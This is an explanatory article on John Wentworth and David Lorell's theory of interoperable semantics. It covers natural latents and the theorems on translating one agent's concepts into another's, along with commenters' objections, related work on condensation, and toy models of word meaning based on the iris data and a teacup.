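# Interoperable semantics: Wentworth and Lorell's model of word meaning

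## What problem is the model meant to solve?

Interoperable semantics is a theory of word meaning proposed by John Wentworth and David Lorell, two researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend). They set it out in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, an essay Wentworth posted on 17 June 2024 to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. In their theory, a word's meaning is a piece of the listener's mental picture of the world, and that piece must have a counterpart in other people's pictures. Wentworth and Lorell call pieces with such counterparts "interoperable". They say their motive is AI interpretability, the attempt to read the concepts inside a neural network, but they start from a problem about how people talk to each other.

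Wentworth and Lorell pose the problem in terms of Bayesian agents, idealised reasoners that assign probabilities to how the world might be and update them on evidence. For example, a woman looking out of her window in the morning can see two observables, whether the street is wet and whether the roof of her car is wet. She cannot see whether it rained in the night, but she supposes that it sometimes does, because that explains why the street and roof tend to be wet together. Rain is a latent variable, or latent, in her model. Her world model is the joint probability distribution over all three variables, in effect a table with a probability for every combination of rain, street and roof.

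Entropy measures her uncertainty in bits. Before she looks, she gives rain a probability of one half, so its entropy is 1 bit, the same as a fair coin toss. Suppose the street is wet after nine in ten rainy nights and, because of the street sweeper, after one in ten dry nights. If she sees a wet street, the probability of rain rises to 0.9 and the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits. If she reads a reliable rain gauge instead, the entropy falls to zero, because she can work out from the number of millimetres whether it rained. Rain then has zero conditional entropy given the gauge. Knowing only that it rained would still leave her uncertain how many millimetres fell.

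### The box, and the two listeners

Carol is telling Alice a story and says, "… and then the fox jumped!" Alice hears a string of sounds and ends up with a jumping fox in her world model. Wentworth and Lorell use the term "semantics box" for whatever turns the sounds into something Alice can condition on, meaning take as given while she updates everything else. The box takes in words and outputs assignments of values to variables in her world model. They use "X = 12.3" as a placeholder for such an output, where X is one of those variables.

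Wentworth and Lorell's first problem is how to model the box. Modeling all of it would take something like a complete human world model, so they ask only about its range of outputs, meaning which pieces of a world model people can attach a word to at all. These pieces are the semantic targets.

The second problem is to explain how two listeners can agree on what a sentence means. Suppose Bob is listening too, and his box outputs Y = 1, where Y is a variable in his model. In daily life Alice and Bob mostly agree about what Carol's sentences mean, or language would not work. But X belongs to Alice's model and Y to Bob's, so it is unclear what their agreement could consist of. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the difficulty with Solomonoff inductors, ideal agents that model the world by finding the shortest computer program that reproduces their observations. If Alice and Bob are inductors running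 on slightly different machines, their shortest programs may contain quite different variables.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) trace this difficulty to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine: models can make exactly the same predictions and still have radically different internal structures. For example, suppose Bob's model of the wet street has no variable for rain. It instead has a latent with four values, one for each combination of wet or dry street and wet or dry roof, and gives them exactly the probabilities that follow from Alice's model. No number of observations of the street and roof could distinguish the two models. Yet Bob's latent does not determine whether it rained, because even a wet street and a wet roof leave Alice only nearly sure, and Alice's latent does not determine the value of Bob's.

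Quine was more cautious than this use of his work suggests. In *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, Quine (1975) considered a stronger thesis about whole scientific theories, that each has a rival that fits the same observations but contradicts it and is not just a rewording of it. He left open whether the thesis is true. In *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*, Johannesson (2022) proved it for a large class of theories, namely those that are consistent, posit infinitely many theoretical entities, and have axioms that a computer could list.

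Quine also described a difference between theories that he did not count as a problem. If the words "electron" and "molecule" are swapped throughout physics, the new theory contradicts the old one on paper, but anyone can remove the contradiction by swapping them back. Wentworth and Lorell need only this kind of translation. Alice and Bob may use any variables they like, as long as some dictionary connects them, and the puzzle arises only where no dictionary exists. Since people do manage to talk, Wentworth and Lorell infer that there is a dictionary for a great many concepts, and their mathematics of "natural latents" is an attempt to state when such a dictionary exists.

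A commenter on *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* argued that Wentworth and Lorell had understated the problem. An inductor predicts its own perceptions, and Alice and Bob see the furniture in the same room from different angles. Even on identical machines, they might each end up with a model built around their own viewpoint, with no objective room in it. People may think in terms of an objective world largely because they have to talk to one another about it. On this view, language is what is interoperable, because people have shaped it to carry content between private perspectives that do not match by default. Wentworth and Lorell instead assume that matching concepts come before words. The authors' side replied that the point was new to them, that understanding interoperable concepts should come first in any case, and that concepts without counterparts might turn out to be rare.

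### What a child can learn from one example

Wentworth and Lorell's best evidence that semantic targets are special is that children learn new words from a handful of examples, and sometimes from one. To see why this is surprising, suppose a child's visual input is a million bits and a word could mean any rule that sorts every possible image into "yes" or "no".

In a smaller case, a picture of two black-or-white pixels can take 4 forms. A rule assigns yes or no to each form, so there are 2^4 = 16 rules, and picking out one takes 4 bits. With a million bits of vision, there are 2^1,000,000 possible images and 2^(2^1,000,000) rules, so picking out one rule takes 2^1,000,000 bits. That number has about 300,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

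Each labelled example gives the child at most one bit of information. If she considered all the rules equally likely, the examples would also teach her nothing about images she had not yet seen. Even after learning the correct label for every possible image but one, she would have to guess the last one at random. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the set of semantic targets must be at least exponentially smaller than the set of variables in the child's model. They restated this in 2025, saying that nearly all the work of finding candidate meanings must happen before the child hears the word.

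Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, described this in the comments as two stages. A child who sees a lot of teddy bears forms a concept of teddy bears, and later somebody supplies the name. Byrnes thought the post conflated the two stages and presented a problem as being about language when the first stage had mostly solved it before anyone spoke. Wentworth and Lorell's side agreed with the two stages and said the post already assumed them. That leaves open what the first stage produces.

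Wentworth and Lorell set three requirements for the class of variables that words can refer to. It must be rich enough to represent the meanings of most everyday words, it must be small enough for a learner to match words to meanings from a few examples, and it must allow some kind of equivalence between the variables of different agents in the same environment. The first two requirements are in tension, because the class of all functions of the visual input is rich enough but far too large to learn from a few examples. They add that the class should be reasonably general and psychologically plausible, and that for now they will accept any class that meets these requirements, even if it is not the right one.

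### Few targets, or a good guess?

Fast learning does not show that the set of possible meanings is small, an objection also raised by the commenter who made the point about perspectives. The set could be immense, provided that child and adult share expectations about which meanings are likely. Suppose Alice must find Bob somewhere in the galaxy, and Bob can send her very few words. If both come from Earth, "the moon" is enough, because she knows which moon he means and that it has only one habitable base. Bob could in principle have directed her to any point in the galaxy, but someone who watched a few rounds of this game would wrongly conclude that there were only a few places to hide.

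Wentworth largely accepted this. He wrote that the claim should be that few targets have "significant prior probability". Another commenter suggested measuring the entropy of the prior (the probabilities the child assigns before hearing the word), and one of the authors agreed that this would probably capture the intuition.

Some arithmetic shows why the revision is right and counting targets was the wrong measure. Suppose a child has 1,000 equally likely candidate meanings for a new word. The entropy is about 10 bits, and if each example rules out nine tenths of the remaining candidates, three examples leave one. Now add 10^30 further candidates that share 1 per cent of the probability between them. The entropy rises only to about 11 bits.

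Even entropy is a slightly inaccurate measure of how hard a particular word is to learn, because it is an average. If the child spread that last 1 per cent of probability over all the 2^(2^1,000,000) rules, the entropy would become astronomical again, although the child would still learn 99 words in 100 as easily as before. Learning a particular word takes log2(1/p) bits, where p is the probability that the child gave to its meaning, and for any of the thousand favourites this stays at about 10. Wentworth's looser wording fits this case better than the precise version does.

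The revision also makes the second requirement depend on the third. Having only a thousand likely meanings in mind helps a child only if they include the meanings the adult has in mind.

Fast learning does not show where the shared favourites come from. They might come from structure in the world that any good learner would find, as Wentworth and Lorell hope, or from human brains, which evolution has built to much the same plan, as another commenter argued. Some clearly depend on words the child already knows. If somebody looks at a tree and a winged slug and shouts "Zib!", a child who knows the word "tree" will assume that the slug is the zib. The child-learning argument establishes a strong shared bias, but not that the bias consists of natural latents.

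### Single words and literal meaning

Another objection is that the definition of the box's output works for sentences but not for single words, and Wentworth and Lorell want semantic targets for words. They define the output as something a listener can condition on. With a sentence, Alice can take it as given that the fox jumped. But if Carol shouts "Ball!", she might mean that a ball is flying at Alice's head, or that they have left the basketball at the court. The word alone makes no claim that could be true or false, so Alice has nothing to condition on.

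This criticism is correct about the box as Wentworth and Lorell drew it. The natural repair is to let a word supply part of an assignment. "Fox" might supply the value "fox" for a variable that records what kind of animal something is. Alice still has to learn which animal is meant from the rest of the sentence or from the situation before she has a fact to update on. Wentworth and Lorell hope that sentence meanings will usually be easy to build from word meanings, but they do not show how to do it.

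They also have their agents take everything literally. In a footnote they set aside implicature, the philosopher Paul Grice's term for what a speaker conveys beyond the literal meaning of the words. For example, "You left the door open" is literally a report, but it is often meant as a request to close it. They leave implicature out because their models are so crude that this is far from the worst omission, and because they expect the framework to handle it later.

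A commenter on the post objected that the framework already relies on the distinction between a sentence's literal content and the other things a listener can infer from it. Alice learns only that Carol uttered certain sounds in a certain tone on a certain occasion. A good Bayesian would condition on all of that, and would draw conclusions about Carol's mood and honesty as well as about foxes. (Carol is telling a story, so a sensible Alice may well conclude nothing about any real fox.) To get from there to "the fox jumped", something must pick out one of these inferences as the content of the sentence. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the box does this. The commenter tentatively suggested that literal inferences hold in every context and the others only in some. This seems a promising place to start, but it is a separate research question, and postponing it leaves the central object of the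 theory undefined.

One commenter objected that language could serve as its own representation. Everything the box outputs is assumed to be communicable, so some sentence must express it, and that sentence could itself be the output. The box would then return its input or a paraphrase of it. To meet the requirement for variables, each sentence could be treated as a variable with the value 1 if true and 0 if false. The commenter called this proposal dumb and trivial, and asked which of the stated criteria it failed.

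The reply from the authors' side used the example of a toddler. An adult points at a cow and says "cow". The toddler points at a different cow and says "cow?", and the adult nods. A theory of meaning should explain how the toddler got the second cow right, and a box that returns the word "cow" doesn't explain this. This is a good reply, and it identifies a condition missing from the official list. The targets must be things the learner can form from sight and touch before she has the word. With that condition added, the trivial proposal fails on learnability. The commenter agreed that people learn most of what is in the box from experience without words, and claimed only that words can express the result, which is compatible with the reply.

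### The quarrel over the title

Wentworth and Lorell open by calling the semantics that linguists study "kinda bullshit". They say it contains some fine mathematics but leaves out most of what people ordinarily mean by "semantics", namely the mental content that a sentence evokes and the match between one person's content and another's. In a more measured footnote, they write that linguists mostly study how the meanings of sentences arise from the meanings of words, whereas Wentworth and Lorell study what the words contribute.

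A commenter who enjoyed the post strongly disliked this framing. The commenter wrote that linguistic work on semantics is enormous and diverse, and that dismissing all of it without naming any looked juvenile and would put off the people best placed to help. The commenter also thought the post conflated human concepts, the smaller number that people can communicate, and the much smaller number that have a settled word. This last complaint matters for the theory because equivalence between minds could at best identify the communicable concepts, and something else would have to explain why so few of them get words.

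Wentworth replied that the rudeness was deliberate. Lorell had suggested softening it, but Wentworth expected useful work to come from people who had tried academic semantics and given up on it, and he wanted to get their attention even though it would annoy the rest. For specialists, he said, he would have started with Richard Montague, the logician whose followers analyse sentences by the conditions under which they are true in an abstract mathematical structure. These structures need not have anything to do with the real world, so his followers can explain how the truth of "the tiger eats the boy" depends on its grammar without saying what a tiger is.

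When the commenter pointed to computational work, some of it Bayesian, Wentworth made a similar complaint. He said the approaches he had seen extract meaning from bodies of text, and so find only relations between words. This fairly describes one large family, the distributional approaches on which large language models rest. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, explain that on the distributional approach a word's meaning depends on its relations to the other words in the model. But the complaint does not describe the whole field well, and Wentworth said he would welcome correction.

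The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) separates semantic theories, which assign contents to expressions, from metasemantic theories, which state the facts that give expressions those contents. Montague's project is semantic, while much of what Wentworth and Lorell want is metasemantic. They can pursue it without thinking semantic theories are a waste of time. They may even need such a theory, since they left out the step from "ball" to a claim about a ball, which is the step linguists have worked on most.

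Wentworth and Lorell are also not the first to look for meaning in a match between minds. Another commenter pointed them to "Semantics, conceptual spaces, and the meeting of minds" by Massimo Warglien and Peter Gärdenfors, which treats meaning as a mapping between individuals' mental spaces rather than between language and the world. In this account, a concept is a convex region of such a space, so if two shades both count as red, every shade between them does too. Conversation takes a meaning from one person's space into another's and back. If the round trip is continuous and the space is convex, closed and bounded, a classical theorem guarantees a fixed point, which is a meaning that comes back unchanged. The speakers can settle on that meaning even if they began with different spaces.

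This is close to what Wentworth and Lorell want, and it has the advantage of describing how people reach agreement by talking. But the theorem guarantees only that some fixed point exists. There may be several, and none of them has to reflect how the world is. Wentworth and Lorell want Alice's and Bob's concepts to match before either has spoken, as a result of the two making the same predictions about the same world.

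## When can one mind's concept be translated into another's?

Wentworth and Lorell published a theorem in September 2025 about two agents, Alice and Bob, who model the same two observables, X1 and X2. Each agent explains the observables with a latent variable, and the two latents may be very different. The theorem gives the conditions under which Alice can be certain that Bob's latent determines hers, regardless of how his model works internally.

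### The conditions

Predictive agreement means that both agents give every combination of X1 and X2 the same probability: P[X1, X2 | Alice's model] = P[X1, X2 | Bob's model]. They may disagree about everything else.

Mediation means that once an agent knows the latent, X1 gives no further information about X2. If Λ is the latent, then P[X1, X2 | Λ] = P[X1 | Λ] × P[X2 | Λ]. The theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's latents both mediate, because a latent that didn't would leave some of the connection between X1 and X2 unexplained. Each latent has to mediate only under its owner's model.

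Redundancy means that either observable alone determines the latent. There are functions f1 and f2 such that Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2), so Λ has zero conditional entropy given either observable.

A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. A thermometer in either of two well-separated chunks gives the same reading, and once Alice knows the temperature, the motions of the molecules in one chunk don't help her predict those in the other. The bias of a die mediates between two rolls, but it is not redundant, because nobody can work out the bias from one roll.

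For an exact case, let X1 and X2 each take a value from 1 to 4, with these probabilities:

| | X2 = 1 | X2 = 2 | X2 = 3 | X2 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X1 = 1** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **X1 = 2** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **X1 = 3** | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| **X1 = 4** | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Suppose Alice's latent is a label, "low" for the block of 1s and 2s and "high" for the block of 3s and 4s. The label is redundant because a 1 or a 2 in either observable means "low". It also mediates, because once she knows the label is "low", X2 is equally likely to be 1 or 2 whatever X1 is. Each observable has 2 bits of entropy and the pair has 3, so the two share 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 bit, which is exactly the bit the label carries.

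### Why the theorem holds

The core result is that any mediator determines any redundant latent. Let Λ be a mediator and Λ′ be redundant, so that Λ′ = f1(X1) = f2(X2). For any given value of Λ, let p be the conditional probability that Λ′ equals some value v.

1. Since f1(X1) and f2(X2) both equal Λ′, each of them equals v with probability p.
2. Given Λ, X1 and X2 are independent, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are independent too. The probability that both equal v is therefore p × p.
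3. But f1(X1) and f2(X2) always match, so the probability that both equal v is simply p.
4. Hence p = p², and p must be 0 or 1.

The value of Λ therefore determines the value of Λ′. Wentworth and Lorell picture the mediator as a pipe between X1 and X2. Anything fully present at both ends must have gone through the pipe, so someone looking at the pipe can see it.

This proof concerns variables in a single probability distribution, while Alice's and Bob's latents belong to separate models. The proof still applies because the two models agree in their predictions. Alice's label is a function of X1, so Bob can compute it in his own model. Since he gives the pairs the same probabilities as Alice does, he agrees that the label computed from X1 always matches the one computed from X2. The label is therefore a redundant latent in Bob's model too, and his own mediator determines it.

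If Bob's latent is also natural, the argument works in both directions, so each latent determines the other and can be translated exactly into it. If Bob's latent only mediates, it may be possible to translate his latent into Alice's but not the reverse. For instance, he might use X1 itself as his latent, which mediates trivially because X1 gives no further information about X2 once he knows it. If X1 is 3, Alice's label must be "high", but Alice can't tell from "high" whether Bob's latent is 3 or 4.

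The same argument shows that Alice needs a natural latent to guarantee translation whichever mediator Bob uses. He might use X1 or X2, so her latent must be a function of each of them separately, which is the redundancy condition. Mediation has to be assumed separately, as a commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's forum version of the paper pointed out. A latent with the same value in every situation is a function of anything Bob could choose, so it translates perfectly but has no content.

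A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator and the largest redundant latent. In an earlier account of the mathematics, Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with two chunks of gas and three latents. The full state of the gas between the chunks is a mediator, but it contains far more than the chunks share. Whether the temperature is above 50°C is a redundant latent, but it leaves out some of what they share. Pressure and temperature together form a natural latent. The full state determines them, and they determine whether the temperature is above 50°C.

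### When the conditions hold only roughly

A tiny change in probabilities can stop a variable from being an exact natural latent. If every combination of X1 and X2 has nonzero probability, then f1(X1) = f2(X2) must hold for every combination, so both functions must be constant. Even a one-in-a-million chance of a pair outside the two blocks would stop Alice's label from being an exact natural latent. The theorem would have little practical use without an approximate version.

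In that version, the mediation error is the number of bits that X1 and X2 still share once an agent knows the mediator. The redundancy error is the entropy remaining in the redundant latent after the agent sees one of the observables. Wentworth and Lorell prove that, given the mediator, the redundant latent's entropy is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

The sum comes from comparing the true distribution with an idealised one in which X1 and X2 are exactly independent given the mediator, and the redundant latent is guessed twice, independently, once from X1 and once from X2. The distance between the two distributions, measured in bits by the KL divergence, is at most the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors. Dropping X1 and X2, which leaves only the mediator and the two values of the redundant latent, cannot increase this distance. The two values always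 match in the true distribution but are independent given the mediator in the idealised one, so the remaining distance is at least the entropy in question.

In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips the coin 1,000 times and takes the median, which in effect records whether heads or tails came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first median is nearly redundant, because the second batch almost always gives the same one. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median, mostly from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. The theorem therefore guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the median. Since the first batch determines its own median exactly,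 only one of the two redundancy errors counts, and the bound falls to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

However, Carol's median is not a natural latent, because it carries less than one of the roughly 3.9 bits of information that the two batches share.

The approximate theorem also explains why rain was hard to translate in the wet-street example. Suppose the car roof is as good a sign of rain as the street is. Each leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about rain, so the bound is 0.94 bits, which guarantees little because rain has only 1 bit of entropy. But Alice can choose larger observables. If X1 is nine such surfaces on the east side of town and X2 is nine on the west side, each set leaves only about 0.005 bits, and any mediator Bob uses must leave at most about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about whether it rained. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observables this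 way because their bounds get worse as the number of separate observables grows.

### Do the agents have to make the same predictions?

The approximate theorem tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy, but it still requires the two minds' predictions to agree exactly. In the June 2024 post, Wentworth and Lorell wrote that they did not know how to relax this condition and that their first attempt had failed. In the discussion of the 2025 paper, they confirmed that the problem remained. The requirement is a serious limitation because no two people assign exactly the same probabilities to anything complicated.

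Translation can fail partly because a small difference in two minds' probabilities can make a large difference in how much information they think two variables share. Suppose Alice is certain that two gauges will both read zero. Bob thinks this is 99 per cent likely, with a 1 per cent chance that both will show the same random string of 1,000 binary digits. The gauges share about 10 bits of information in Bob's model and none in Alice's, and his natural latent for them has no counterpart in her model.

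Wentworth and Lorell mainly get around this with a version of the theorem that doesn't use probabilities, from *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024). In its example, a customer points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those, and the bartender brings another of the same kind. The customer and bartender are both Solomonoff inductors, so each looks for the shortest description of the drinks in the room. A string mediates if the shortest description of all the drinks together can consist of that string plus a separate remainder for each drink. It is redundant if the shortest description of each drink on its own can consist of that string plus a remainder. If the customer and the bartender each have a string that meets both conditions, a short program converts either string into the other.

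This removes the need for matching predictions, but it requires the agents to have seen the same data, and nobody can compute shortest descriptions in general. One reader noted that the post gives no rigorous example of a string that passes both tests. The post also assumes that both agents run on the same machine, although the puzzle began with agents on slightly different ones. That assumption is probably harmless, because if a short program can translate between the machines, it adds only its own length to the errors.

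The objection about private viewpoints applies to both versions. Both theorems need observables that appear in both models, but if Alice sees the front of a teapot and Bob sees the back, there may be none. The commenter who raised this objection granted that an agent might form a two-part model, with a description of the world that isn't tied to any viewpoint and a pointer to the agent whose perceptions it is predicting. The theorem could then apply to that description, but an inductor doesn't need to communicate, so it may never form one.

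The theorem can apply even when Alice and Bob have different viewpoints. Let X1 be what Alice sees and X2 what Bob sees. Either view reveals the colour of the teapot, so the colour is redundant and could form part of a natural latent. However, the theorem requires Alice's model to include Bob's view and Bob's model to include Alice's, and nothing in it explains why they should. Wentworth's plan to understand the shared concepts first is reasonable, but the theorem then assumes a shared world without explaining how agents come to have one.

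### Latents with noise in them

Wentworth and Lorell have used two definitions of a natural latent, and the difference matters for translation. The 2025 paper uses the deterministic definition, in which each observable determines the latent. The older, stochastic definition requires only that once an agent has seen one observable, the other gives no further information about the latent, though the agent may still be unsure of the latent's value.

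Suppose Bob's latent for the two blocks is the label plus the result of an unrelated coin toss. It meets the stochastic definition because the toss is independent of X1 and X2. But Alice's label does not determine the toss, so the two latents are not equivalent. If Alice added a toss of her own, neither latent would determine the other. Stochastic natural latents match only in what they imply about the observables, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledged in a note added in June 2024.

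Unfortunately, many natural examples are stochastic. For instance, no finite number of flips can determine a coin's exact bias. Stochastic latents are also easier to find in data, since a researcher can look for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. Wentworth and Lorell therefore conjectured that wherever a good stochastic natural latent exists, a nearly as good deterministic one exists too. A commenter gave the example of a mirror that fogs up and skin that gets goosebumps at about the same temperature. Either one shows which side of that threshold the temperature is on, but not its exact value.

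The conjecture is easy to prove when no approximation is involved, because the observables must fall into blocks like those in the table, and the block label is the deterministic latent. The approximate case was much harder. Wentworth and Lorell offered a bounty for a proof in April 2025 and announced their own that August, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found an invalid step that nobody could repair. The error doesn't affect the September 2025 theorems, which use only the deterministic definition, but it made it uncertain how many real cases they cover.

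Lorell proved the conjecture in August 2026, after about a month of work with large language models. A computer has checked the proof in the language Lean. In the proof, a latent's total error is the sum of its mediation error and its two redundancy errors. Any two observables with finitely many values have a deterministic latent whose total error is at most C times that of the best stochastic latent, with the same C in every case. Lorell's value for C was 1771, which contributors to the follow-up discussion lowered to 698 and then to 96. One contributor found that C cannot be below 1.948, and also proved a version for any number of observables, with a bound that depends on that number.

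The size of C matters because an empty latent, one with the same value in every situation, is always available, and its total error is just the information that the observables share. The new theorem's guarantee therefore improves on an empty latent only if the stochastic errors add up to less than 1/96 of the shared information. The errors for Carol's coin are far above that limit. The bias mediates perfectly, but each batch gives about half a bit of information about the bias beyond what the other gives, so the total error is about 1 bit. The theorem then guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most about 96 bits, while an empty latent has an error of 3.9 bits. If C were about 2, as Lorell's numerical tests suggest, the bound would be about 2 bits, which is better than the empty latent. Lorell has proved the principle, but not yet with a constant small enough to be useful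 in cases like this one.

A tidier version of the conjecture, which required the deterministic latent to mediate at least as well as the stochastic one, is false. The counterexample uses two slightly unreliable copies of one bit and a latent that reveals the first copy one time in a hundred and is otherwise blank. This latent mediates slightly better than an empty one and has almost no redundancy error. A deterministic latent can mediate as well only by revealing the bit every time, which makes the redundancy error a hundred times larger.

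### Many concepts at once

A natural latent is a single variable that holds everything a set of observables has in common, but people's concepts overlap and nest. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, deals with whole systems of latents. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), notes that the theory's aims and methods closely resemble those of work on natural latents.

In condensation, each latent has a list of the observables it contributes to, and the latents that contribute to an observable must together be enough to reconstruct it. The system has a score for each set of observables, which is the total entropy of all the latents that contribute to anything in the set, counting for each latent only the entropy that remains once the latents above it are known. The score can never be lower than the entropy of the observables in the set, and a condensation is perfect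 if its score equals that entropy for every set.

In the two-block example, Alice's shared latent is the label, and she has a private bit for each observable that records which of the block's two values it takes. To reconstruct X2, she needs the label and one private bit, a total of 2 bits, which is exactly the entropy of X2. Bob's shared latent is X1, so he needs the 2 bits of X1 and a private bit to reconstruct X2, a total of 3 bits. His score is 1 bit too high because his shared latent also records which value X1 takes within its block, which is irrelevant to X2.

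Points on a plane might fall into four clusters, arranged in two pairs. Each cluster has a latent that gives its centre and contributes only to the points in that cluster. A latent above it gives the centre of the pair and contributes to the points in both clusters. Alice might record a cluster's centre by its position on the plane, and Bob by its distance and direction from the centre of the pair. Alice's latent and Bob's latent need not determine each other. Eisenstat's agreement theorem therefore compares bundles, each made up of a latent and all the latents above it. If both condensations are perfect, the corresponding bundles determine each other. If they are imperfect, some information may end up in neighbouring latents. A more general theorem allows for this by recovering one agent's concept from a slightly larger bundle of the other's latents. *Research Directions in Condensation*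 (2026) calls it the "objectivity theorem".

In March 2026, researchers showed that the agreement result for natural latents is a special case. If a natural latent contributes to all the observables, and each observable also has a private latent for its remaining detail, the result is a perfect condensation with nothing above the shared latent. The bundle is then just the natural latent, so two agents' versions of it must determine each other. Conversely, combining every latent in a condensation that contributes to more than one observable gives a weak natural latent, which can be recovered from all the observables but one.

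Condensation therefore comes closer to a vocabulary than a single natural latent does. But as Demski observes in *Condensation and Relevance*, both theories assume that the agents already agree on a few given variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, and derive the shared abstract concepts from those.

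## Which word meanings can the model handle?

Wentworth and Lorell built two small models, which they call toys, to show how natural latents could serve as word meanings. In one, words name clusters of similar things. In the other, nouns name kinds of shape and verbs name kinds of movement. Together they cover only a small part of everyday vocabulary.

### Words as names for clusters

Suppose Alice has measured many flowers and noticed that they fall into groups, which she hasn't named yet. Her latent is the cluster label, which records the group a flower belongs to, and her observables are the flower's measurements. Redundancy requires that she can still tell the group when she ignores any one measurement. If her label and Bob's are both natural latents, and Alice and Bob agree in their predictions about new flowers, a word can attach to a value such as "cluster 2". Alice already has the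 clusters, so she needs only about one named flower from each to learn the words.

Lorell tried this on the iris data, a standard set of about 150 flowers with four measurements each. As *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* reports, Lorell fitted a Gaussian mixture, which gives each cluster a bell curve for each measurement and treats the measurements as independent within a cluster. Lorell fitted it twice from different starting points, and the two results play the parts of Alice and Bob. The redundancy error for a measurement is the information about the label, in bits, that an agent loses on average by ignoring it:

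| Measurement ignored | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | 0.021 | 0.034 |
| Sepal width | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| Petal length | 0.048 | 0.031 |
| Petal width | 0.089 | 0.177 |
| Sum | 0.168 | 0.246 |

(Alice's column adds up to 0.169 as printed, presumably because of rounding.)

If there are no errors, two flowers that Bob puts in the same cluster must also have the same label in Alice's model. Within Bob's cluster the four measurements vary independently, so he can get from one flower to the other by changing one measurement at a time, and every flower along the way is possible. Alice's label can't change at any step, because she can always recover it from the three measurements that stayed the same. When redundancy is only approximate, each of the four steps can introduce a small error, so the bound adds up all four.

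It also includes the uncertainty about flowers near a border between clusters. Even with all four measurements, Alice and Bob each have an average of 0.099 bits of uncertainty about the label. Given Bob's label, the uncertainty about Alice's should therefore be at most 0.168 + 0.099 + 0.099 = 0.366 bits. In the other direction, the bound is 0.246 + 0.099 + 0.099 = 0.444 bits. The measured uncertainty was 0.222 bits in both directions, out of about 1.57, so each label removes about 86 per cent of the uncertainty about the other. Alice can't learn more about a flower from Bob's label than from its measurements, so at least 0.099 of the remaining 0.222 bits comes from flowers she couldn't place with certainty anyway.

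This illustrates the arithmetic well, but it is a weak test of the theory. Both runs used the same algorithm and the same four features, so they provide little evidence about minds that work differently. The runs also make different predictions, which the theorem doesn't allow, so strictly its bounds don't apply. Neither run involved speakers or words. The iris data include the names of three species, but Wentworth and Lorell don't report comparing the clusters with those names.

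The mediation error is zero only because the fitted model assumes that measurements are independent within each cluster. In real irises they are correlated. Among the 50 flowers of the species *Iris virginica*, sepal length and petal length have a correlation of about 0.86, because larger flowers tend to have both longer sepals and longer petals. For measurements with a bell-shaped distribution, that correlation amounts to about 1 bit of shared information, four times the sum of Bob's redundancy errors. A learner who predicted the flowers better than Alice and Bob would notice the correlation, and would need a latent for size as well as one for the cluster.

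The redundancy test was also easy. Lorell dropped one measurement and kept three, whereas the 2025 theorem requires each observable to determine the latent on its own. Dropping one is enough for the bound above, but it doesn't show that Alice could recognise an iris from the width of a sepal alone.

### Which features?

Lorell gave Alice and Bob the same four measurements, and the model depends on that choice. Suppose petal length and petal width vary independently within a cluster, with standard deviations of 5 and 2 millimetres. If Bob records their sum and difference instead, he has the same information. But within the cluster his two features now have a correlation of (25 − 4)/(25 + 4), or about 0.72, so the cluster label no longer mediates between them. He could record the length in inches without this problem, because changing how he writes down a single observable doesn't change how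 he divides the information among them.

So Alice and Bob must agree on features before they can agree on clusters, and agreeing on features may require some earlier agreement. Wentworth proposes stopping at nearness in space and time. He is willing to assume that different minds will share a sense of what is close to what, and will therefore divide the world into the states of small regions at particular moments. *Results don’t discuss encoding/representation of abstractions*, from an online discussion of the same mathematics, argues in support that it makes little sense to use variables that mix the states of, for example, five patches of space that are far apart, and that an agent's senses won't normally deliver such mixtures.

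That seems a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't account for a measurement like the length of a sepal. The length isn't the state of a small region, and nobody can measure it without first picking out the sepal. The theory also has to explain how to identify things from the states of regions, and the teacup model tries to do this.

### A teacup's shape and path

A simulation that tracks the position and orientation of 1,000 particles in a teacup over 1,000 moments needs 6 million numbers, because position and orientation take three each. But a teacup hardly bends, so its particles keep the same places relative to one another. Alice can describe almost everything in the simulation with the path of one reference particle, which takes 6,000 numbers, and the arrangement of the others around it, which takes about 6,000 more. Wentworth and Lorell call the path the trajectory and the arrangement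 the geometry.

The shape of Alice's cup is redundant across times because she can read it off from the cup's state at any one moment. It also mediates, and is therefore a natural latent, if the cup moves around so much that, between two distant moments, its shape is the only thing about the earlier state that helps her predict the later one. Many cups don't move around that much. If Alice's cup goes back to the same hook every night, its earlier location also helps her predict its later state, so the natural latent will combine the shape with the hook.

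The cup's path is a natural latent across its particles. It is redundant because one particle's path reveals the path of the whole cup, and it mediates because once Alice knows the cup's path, she has nothing left to learn about any particle. This works only if she already knows the cup's shape, a limitation that Wentworth and Lorell point out and leave for a fuller version of the model.

So far Alice has one cup and one path, but the word "teacup" applies to a whole category, so Wentworth and Lorell reuse the cluster model. The shapes of the many objects Alice meets form clusters, such as teacups. Their paths also form clusters, such as free fall. Nouns for rigid objects would typically name clusters of shapes, and verbs would name clusters of paths.

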